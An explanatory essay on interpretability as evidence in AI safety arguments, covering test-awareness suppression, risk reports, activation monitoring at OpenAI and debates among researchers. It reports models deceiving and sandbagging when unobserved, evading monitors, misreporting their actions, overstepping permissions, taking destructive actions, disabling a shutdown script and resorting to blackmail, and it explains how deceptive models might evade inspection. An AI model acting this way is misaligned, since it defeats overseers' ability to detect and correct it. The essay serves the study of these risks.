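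Internal methods helped more when examples were scarce. With only three example decisions, relevance patching added about ten points. But for rules that used four fields, every agent scored between 57 and 61 percent, when always giving the more common answer would have scored between 50 and 60. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI system spend about 25 hours trying to improve the methods. It ran 78 experiments and gained one or two points over relevance patching, mostly within the margin of error.

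Gemma 2 2B is far smaller than current commercial models, and the researchers note that real behaviour seldom depends on neatly labelled fields. Unlike a human auditor, the agents could not choose which cases to examine. The autoencoders came from a public collection made for the original model before the researchers planted the rules, so they may have lacked features for what the models learned afterwards. These limits make it hard to say how the methods would rank in other settings. Zhong and colleagues argue that real audits will probably be harder than their test, because a simple rule over ten visible fields should be among the easiest hidden rules to recover.

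### Suppressing the awareness of being tested

The most distinctive use of interpretability in a developer's own assessments concerns models that may behave well only because they recognise a test. Researchers can use steering to check for this:

1. Find a direction in the activations that represents the idea of being in a test.
2. Repeat the behavioural tests while suppressing activity in that direction.
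3. Compare how often the model misbehaves with and without the suppression.

When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, it suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and found that this sometimes made misaligned behaviour more common. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, described using autoencoders and other probing methods to look for deception, strategic manipulation and awareness of tests. Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days later, and by then such checks were a routine part of the assessment.

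Interpretability methods produced a warning about Opus 4.7. According to the technology site allthings.how, fewer than 1 percent of transcripts in the standard behavioural audit contained any mention that the model might be in a test. Yet suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested increased its deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models. The transcripts alone would have given little reason to suspect this. Anthropic said the finding needed further work and released the model without fully resolving the issue.

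If deception increases when researchers suppress a model's representation of being tested, the suppression might have removed the model's reason for behaving well, or it might only have disrupted the model, as Grosse warned steering could. Suppressing random directions by the same amount would help to tell these apart, because if disruption is the cause, random suppression should increase deception too. If deception does not increase, the result would be harder for a certifier to use, because the model could represent tests in other directions that the researchers had not found.

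Interpretability has also helped Anthropic interpret misbehaviour it had already seen. The system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. If so, teaching the model which actions are forbidden would not be enough to stop it. But a feature for wrongdoing can also be active because the model is representing how other people would judge an action. Grosse's Voldemort example raised the same problem.

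### What Anthropic's risk argument rests on

Anthropic once suggested a larger role for interpretability. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, ties safeguards to a model's capabilities. Anthropic said then that the safeguards for a future, more dangerous class of models might depend on unsolved research problems, such as using interpretability to demonstrate mechanistically that a model is unlikely to do certain catastrophic things. That is close to the fourth step of the interpretability reply.

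Under the same policy, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, consists of eight claims:

1. Models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they keep hidden.
2. Known misalignment is expected to do little harm.
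3. Severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is expected to do little harm.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. They are somewhat likely to do so even if misalignment is pervasive and unnoticed.
7. Anthropic has considered the relevant threats well enough.
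8. The risk that somebody has deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

None of the eight claims mentions interpretability. The third comes closest to claiming that a danger is absent, and four arguments support it. Experience with earlier Anthropic models and Anthropic's alignment assessment each suggest that such misalignment is unlikely. Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial and an examination of how Anthropic trained the models in question each suggest that it is somewhat unlikely. Evidence from model internals fits most naturally into the argument from the alignment assessment, because these assessments include interpretability analyses alongside behavioural tests.

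The conclusion, "very unlikely", is stronger than any of the four arguments for it. Combining them is reasonable if they could fail for different reasons. But the first and last arguments are both weaker if models can hide misalignment from the assessments, because Anthropic's experience with earlier models also depends partly on assessments. The report lists as limitations that models may be aware of tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find.

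This argument resembles the way certifiers approved aircraft software. Both base confidence on a record of earlier products, control of the development process, tests and containment. A mechanistic demonstration would have to explain how the model produces its behaviour, but this argument does not. Its claims also use words such as "unlikely" and "low", which an outsider cannot compare with a numerical limit like one failure in a billion hours.

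Anthropic has changed its overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment once in recent months, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raised it from "very low" to "low". Nearly three months earlier, the Mythos 5 card had reported that the model knew some of its actions were transgressive. The September card attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the rating changed because of what the models did outside their permitted limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at "low" and referred to the August report for the argument.

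### Activation monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI uses evidence from inside its models mainly to monitor them while they run. It expanded its monitoring after some of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect the model's activations at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious violation within another 30. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

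Such classifiers are probes, so they can flag a suspicious moment but not explain it. Because they are the first screen, their misses matter more than their false alarms, which the investigators can dismiss.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published with the model on 3 September, doesn't mention interpretability. Its evidence that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, is behavioural. For instance, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This shows an improvement but doesn't establish how large the remaining risk could be.

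The overview also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors rely heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Astra has more control over this text and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When staff instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to do so. The company concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes the company naming activation monitoring as one possibility.

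Later that month OpenAI set out how it might make a safety case for training a model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring. They include checks of the training data, isolated test environments, tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before work has to stop. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complexity emerges at each new level of capability. Proponents of interpretability hope to remove much the same obstacle, but the guidelines, as reported, are meant to manage it from outside the network.

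### Which evidence decided releases

Developers have explained some of their decisions to release or withhold a model, and none of those decisions rested mainly on interpretability. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public, giving it only to selected organisations to help them fix their software. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, attributes this to the model's ability to find unknown security flaws in nearly all important software. Anthropic could establish this ability by letting the model look for flaws and checking what it found. With Opus 4.7, internal evidence gave a reason for caution, but Anthropic did not treat it as a reason to delay.

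OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test, because the reason was misalignment, not capability. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also worse at asking for permission before continuing with tasks, sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe. Both faults appeared in tests of the model's behaviour. An auditor can discover the first by comparing the model's account with a record of its actions, without examining its activations.

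The model showed these faults. A developer who relied on the same tests to approve a model would have to assume that it had no faults it could conceal, and OpenAI's results with Astra make that assumption harder to defend. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but it still describes monitoring in terms of what a model's reasoning and actions reveal.

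## If understanding stays partial, what is it good for?

Partial understanding of a network can still reduce risk, and it might strengthen a safety argument that relies mostly on tests and containment. So far, developers have used interpretability mainly for warnings and explanations, and have based their decisions to release or withhold a model on other evidence.

### Five routes to lower risk

In 2022 Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, collected 19 arguments for why interpretability might help to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI. He described *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* as scattered, early-stage thoughts. Most of the arguments belong to one of five kinds, which need very different amounts of understanding:

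| Route | Aim | Understanding required |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Find out whether a model is deceptive or otherwise dangerous | Partial to find a danger, nearly complete to rule one out |
| Explaining incidents | Work out why a model misbehaved | The main cause of one behaviour |
| Guiding training | Correct what a model is learning | The relevant part, with tools that stay accurate when training acts on them |
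| Basic science | Learn how networks work in general | Deep, but perhaps only of a few small networks |
| Persuading others | Give sceptics, rivals and regulators evidence of a danger | One convincing case |

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes an incident that researchers explained without examining the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a series of mathematics problems when it learned it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought and concluded that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. Another organisation, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted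 even with this instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

Researchers working with the DeepMind team used partial understanding of a model to guide its training. They tried to stop it from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example and that they could not remove from the data. While the model trained, they removed its internal activity along the directions for the unwanted concept. The method helped prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. The researchers needed to find the right directions but did not need to explain the rest of the network.

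Another project supervised by the DeepMind team studied what a model gains from being trained to reason at length. The trained model differed from the original mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where it went back over its work. The researchers then had the original model write and used the trained one only to signal when to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the improvement, so the original model already had much of the ability, and training had mostly taught it when to use it.

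Of the uses for interpretability, persuading people that AI risks are real may require the least understanding. In his April 2025 essay on the urgency of interpretability, Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world conditions, because nobody could detect such thoughts in a model as they occurred. That left theoretical arguments, which some people find compelling and others laughable. A single well-documented case could change minds even if most of the network stayed unexplained.

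### What an audit for deception requires

The interpretability reply depends on auditing, which is the most demanding route when the aim is to rule out a danger. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, set out the difficulties in order in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). He distinguishes understanding one piece of a model, such as a single attention head, from answering a question about all of it, such as whether it contains deception anywhere. He also distinguishes inspecting a finished model, following its development during training, and training it on what the tools report. The result is eight levels, numbered roughly by difficulty:

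| Task | Parts of a model | All of a model that isn't deceptive | All of a deceptive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the finished model | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Follow how it develops | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Train on what the tools report | 3 | 6 | 8 |

Hubinger expects the two tasks at level 7 to be equally hard. He defines a deceptive model as one that understands its training well enough to play along with it. Such a model might evade inspection through simple strategies, such as seldom thinking about deception or committing itself to behave well until something very unusual happens. It would not need to know how its thoughts appear in its activations, just as a person might learn to fool a lie detector by changing how they think.

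Tools that reach only level 4 or 5 therefore work if the model is not deceptive, but they cannot show whether it is. Hubinger sees a way around this at level 6, where developers could train a model to lack something that deception requires. For example, if deception requires planning far ahead, they could ensure that the model plans only a short way ahead. This approach fails if the model can become deceptive anyway, and Hubinger notes that a short-sighted model might cooperate with later versions of itself and behave much like a far-sighted one.

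Nearly all results on ordinary language models still only partly reach the first two levels. That is enough for some incidents and some scientific questions, but it leaves a certifier far from level 7.

### The case against nearly every route

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) rejected most of Nanda's list, though he admitted to overstating some claims to encourage discussion. One of his main targets was auditing for deception. Hubinger's ordering partly supports him, because understanding pieces of a model cannot show that the whole is honest. But an audit can be useful without showing this. In the blind audit described earlier, for example, researchers found a hidden objective.

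Segerie also doubts that interpretability will help people predict future systems, because researchers have mostly used it to explain behaviour after the fact. The sparse-model researchers predicted from a mechanism that long lists would cause bracket errors, and found the same errors in ordinary models. But those models had similar abilities, and predicting the behaviour of a much more capable successor would be harder. Google DeepMind partly agrees. It expects most findings about models very different from future systems to have no direct use, and the methods to matter more than the findings.

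Segerie also argues that researchers should work on each safety goal directly instead of hoping that one line of research will serve many goals. Someone who wants a detector for harmful requests can train one, and the ordinary probe beat sparse autoencoders at that task. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied under Segerie's post that this is the wrong way to reason about new science, because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. When DeepMind's team later made a similar case for direct work, Ngo asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world. His argument is a reason to fund some open-ended research, but a certifier cannot count a breakthrough that hasn't happened as evidence.

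Segerie thinks conceptual advances are more urgent, and that interpretability probably won't contribute to them. Hubinger agrees that developers need a clear idea of what kind of model they want, but he expects that to be the easier part. He considers transparency the hardest thing to replace, because without it developers can't see how changes in training affect a model's internal structure and would have to get that structure right on the first try.

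Segerie also warns that successful interpretability could speed up AI capabilities. Others have answered that transparency research has had almost no such effect, but *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Christopher Potts of Stanford University, lists several improvements that came from interpretability. In 2013, for instance, researchers used a new method of explaining image networks to find a network that outperformed all earlier ones. The discovery of a text-copying mechanism in transformers also led to better designs for a rival type of language model. Potts offers these cases to show that interpretability is useful, but they also make it hard to maintain that it helps only safety. They don't show that the harm outweighs the benefit, which depends on how much interpretability sped up capabilities and how much it improved safety.

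Critics also charge that interpretability gives false comfort. If researchers found signs of deception and retrained the model until the signs disappeared, they would not know whether they had removed the deception or only made it undetectable. A persuasive picture of a network could also give people false reassurance. The best reply is that behavioural tests can mislead people too, and that interpretability sometimes exposes this. According to DeepMind's team, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in Anthropic's existing alignment tests until researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, after which it misbehaved about 8 percent of the time.

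*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* points out that a general critique must show that interpretability makes no noticeable difference to safety in the vast majority of plausible futures, so a defender needs only one reasonably likely way for it to help. That is a fair standard for deciding whether to fund research. A developer who wants to rely on interpretability in a safety argument has to meet a much higher standard, because the burden of proof is then on the developer.

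### The pragmatic and the ambitious programmes

By December 2025, the DeepMind team that Nanda leads had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. It was disappointed by progress, including its own, because obstacles such as superposition, backup components and the errors of sparse autoencoders remained. Models had also begun to reason in long chains and use outside tools, which most existing methods handle badly.

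The team now chooses problems that matter for future AI and measures progress with "proxy tasks", which are tasks on today's models with an objective result. For example, researchers might try to identify a goal planted in a model, or find a small change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving. They try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only when those fail. The suppression of test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 illustrates this approach. The best method used a direction that researchers calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

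Google DeepMind says that in a strict sense it is giving up on complete reverse-engineering, although it cannot rule out that others will succeed. Its researchers think a network has some clear structure that determines the main features of its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules. They are willing to either ignore the messy rules or limit their effects. The choice would matter a great deal to a certifier, because an ignored rule could cause the failure the certifier is concerned about, while a proven limit on its effects would be valuable evidence.

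Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a similar standard, judging the field by whether its findings lead to concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that such standards can drive out understanding. Methods that look inside a model take more resources than methods that don't, yet have to compete with them on the same measure, so only work that scores well survives. DeepMind's team recognises a related danger. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a test and still miss strategic deception.

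Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who helped train the sparse transformers described earlier, defended the original aim in a personal capacity in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). He compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by printing messages. Each message gives a little information and can mislead, whereas a proper debugger immediately shows the programmer which assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects advanced AI to be very different from current models. People who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail.

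Gao disputes that ambitious research lacks good measures of progress. He argues that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, which leaves plenty of room to improve, and that researchers can adopt stricter tests as their methods get better. He cites the circuit that completes a sentence with the right name, which has 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. His team's circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He admits the comparison is imperfect, because his team built new models instead of explaining existing ones. His next goal is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, a 2018 language model. Building it could show researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

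A reader asked Gao what full understanding would mean, arguing that nobody could hold all the detail of an advanced model in their head. If a person only had to be able to answer any specific question, given enough time, they would still need to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidated the answer. If a robust but unproven answer were enough, the reader saw little reason to call the aim ambitious. Another reader defended the aim, arguing that developers who act on the signals of a pragmatic method give models an incentive to hide what the method detects, while a real understanding of the fault might let developers correct its cause.

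Researchers in the two programmes disagree mainly about what to work on. Both groups accept that current explanations are incomplete, and DeepMind's team wants ambitious research to continue as one bet among several. Nanda also doubts that any method can give highly reliable assurance about superintelligent systems, so he thinks a pragmatic researcher isn't giving up a guarantee that another approach could provide. The difference still matters for the interpretability reply, because only the ambitious programme aims at an account complete enough for the third step, and it is furthest from its goal.

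### Can interpretability keep up?

Amodei's 2025 essay describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also made a more cautious forecast, betting strongly that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035) interpretability would work like a brain scan, reliably diagnosing problems even in very advanced AI.

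Amodei expected powerful AI to arrive before the reliable brain scan. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* reports that Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines would probably emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, though the post is sceptical of this forecast. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such systems were likely if existing trends continued for another year or two, which would mean 2027 or 2028. By his figures, the brain scan would arrive two to eight years after the systems it is needed for.

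Amodei's 2026 essays put more emphasis on speed and regulation. In January he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from autonomously building its own next generation, as quoted in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*. In June he proposed treating the most advanced models like aircraft, with mandatory testing by qualified outsiders for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Governments could block models that posed an unacceptable risk. None of the five elements he lists requires developers to explain how a model works. In 2025 he had argued that it was too early to require inspections of how models work by law, because it wasn't clear what a law should ask for.

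The goal for 2027 is also much weaker than what a certifier needs. A method that detects most problems could still miss the rare and well-hidden ones, and a clean result would then leave a risk far above any aviation limit. With months until 2027, Anthropic still doesn't mention interpretability in its main claims about misalignment.

New models can also arrive faster than researchers can study them. *Over eight months of progress in two* compares Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, which followed on 7 April. Using scores read off a graph, it estimates that Mythos Preview gained about eight points on an index of capabilities, a gain that had previously taken about six months. One jump does not establish a faster trend, but even at the old pace, a team that needed a year to explain a model would finish long after a newer model had replaced it.

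The delay matters less if explanations carry over from one model to the next. Recurring circuits and general knowledge of the kind Gao hopes for would help, but a new design could make much of this obsolete. More time would help too. Amodei suggested in 2025 that export controls on chips might give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability. That extra time would close the gap only if both his forecasts came true at the most favourable end of their ranges.

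Simple methods have kept up much better. Researchers at Anthropic suppressed test awareness in a leading model before its release, even though their understanding of how that awareness worked was very incomplete. The fifth step of the reply is therefore plausible for partial evidence but doubtful for complete explanations.

### AI systems as interpreters

The amount of work is a strong reason to automate it. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits. Gao and colleagues needed about a day for each of the simple circuits they studied in their sparse models, and at that rate a million circuits would take one person about 4,000 years. There are even more features than circuits. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, too many to label by hand, so Anthropic has AI systems label them.

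AI systems can now also carry out some whole investigations, which DeepMind's team counts among the field's real achievements. But results have been modest on harder tasks, such as one system's attempt to improve methods for finding hidden decision rules and another's descriptions of individual weights in sparse transformers.

Some interpretability tools use a language model to put another model's activations into words. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that such a tool may describe thoughts the other model never had. Users cannot trace which part of the activations led to the description. A fluent but false description could be worse than none, because an auditor might stop looking.

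Honest mistakes are easier to deal with than deliberate ones. Suppose an AI interpreter labels a million features, and people check 3,000 of the labels at random without finding an error. By the 3/n rule, the error rate is probably below 0.1 percent, which still allows up to 1,000 wrong labels. But if the interpreter deliberately mislabelled ten features that matter, the sample would have only about a 3 percent chance of including any of them.

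Developers can rely less on the interpreter's honesty. They can ask for explanations that make testable predictions and test those with a separate program. A formal proof would be better still. They can also use a weaker model that has shown no capacity for sabotage as the interpreter, as in Grosse's sketch, though it may fail to understand a much more capable one. And they can plant flaws to see whether the interpreter reports them, but a deceptive interpreter might recognise the exercise and report only the planted flaws. Developers would still need a trustworthy check, but that may be easier to build than a trustworthy interpreter.

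### Combining partial evidence

Partial evidence can support a layered argument, in which several imperfect safeguards together make harm unlikely. What matters is how often one layer catches the flaws that the others miss. Suppose 100 models have dangerous flaws, and behavioural tests catch 80 of them. Internal inspection would catch 60 of the 100 if developers used it alone. The number left after both depends on which 60:

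| Flaws that inspection catches | Caught among the 20 that tests miss | Flawed models left |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly those that tests also catch | 2 | 18 |
| Unrelated to those that tests catch | 12 | 8 |
| Especially those that tests miss | 19 | 1 |

Inspection has the same success rate in every row, but it adds anywhere from almost nothing to nearly everything the behavioural tests missed. An ordinary benchmark would not reveal this difference. Researchers would have to try inspection on flawed models that had already passed the behavioural tests, and those models are the hardest to build. Google DeepMind lists "decorrelated evidence", meaning evidence that goes wrong for different reasons from the rest, among interpretability's particular strengths. This is plausible but needs testing for each pair of methods.

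Layers of safety checks can fail together for several reasons. If researchers record activations only during tests, a model that behaves well because it recognises a test may have normal-looking activations too. Suppressing its awareness of the test might help, but only if researchers find the right direction in its activations. In the work on Sonnet 4.5, suppressing several directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not make it more likely to resort to blackmail. A developer who had tried only those directions could have concluded that test awareness made no difference. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a direction for test awareness might contain concepts related to misbehaviour, so suppressing it could itself cause the misbehaviour researchers were looking for. DeepMind's team does not think this happened with Sonnet 4.5, but considers it important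 to check for.

Training can also make layers fail together. If developers use an internal monitor's output as a training signal, the model may learn to behave well in tests and avoid setting off the monitor while the underlying fault remains. Hubinger's third, sixth and eighth levels are about preventing this, and in 2022 he knew of essentially no progress on even the easiest of them. If one family of AI models writes the tests, monitors the activations and interprets the features, a single blind spot could also affect all three.

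People can also make one safeguard depend on another. A developer who trusts an inspection that finds no problems might shorten the behavioural tests or loosen the limits on what the model may do. The inspection would then reduce risk only if it added more protection than those changes removed. Developers can avoid this by choosing the other safeguards before they see the inspection's result, and by using that result only to add restrictions.
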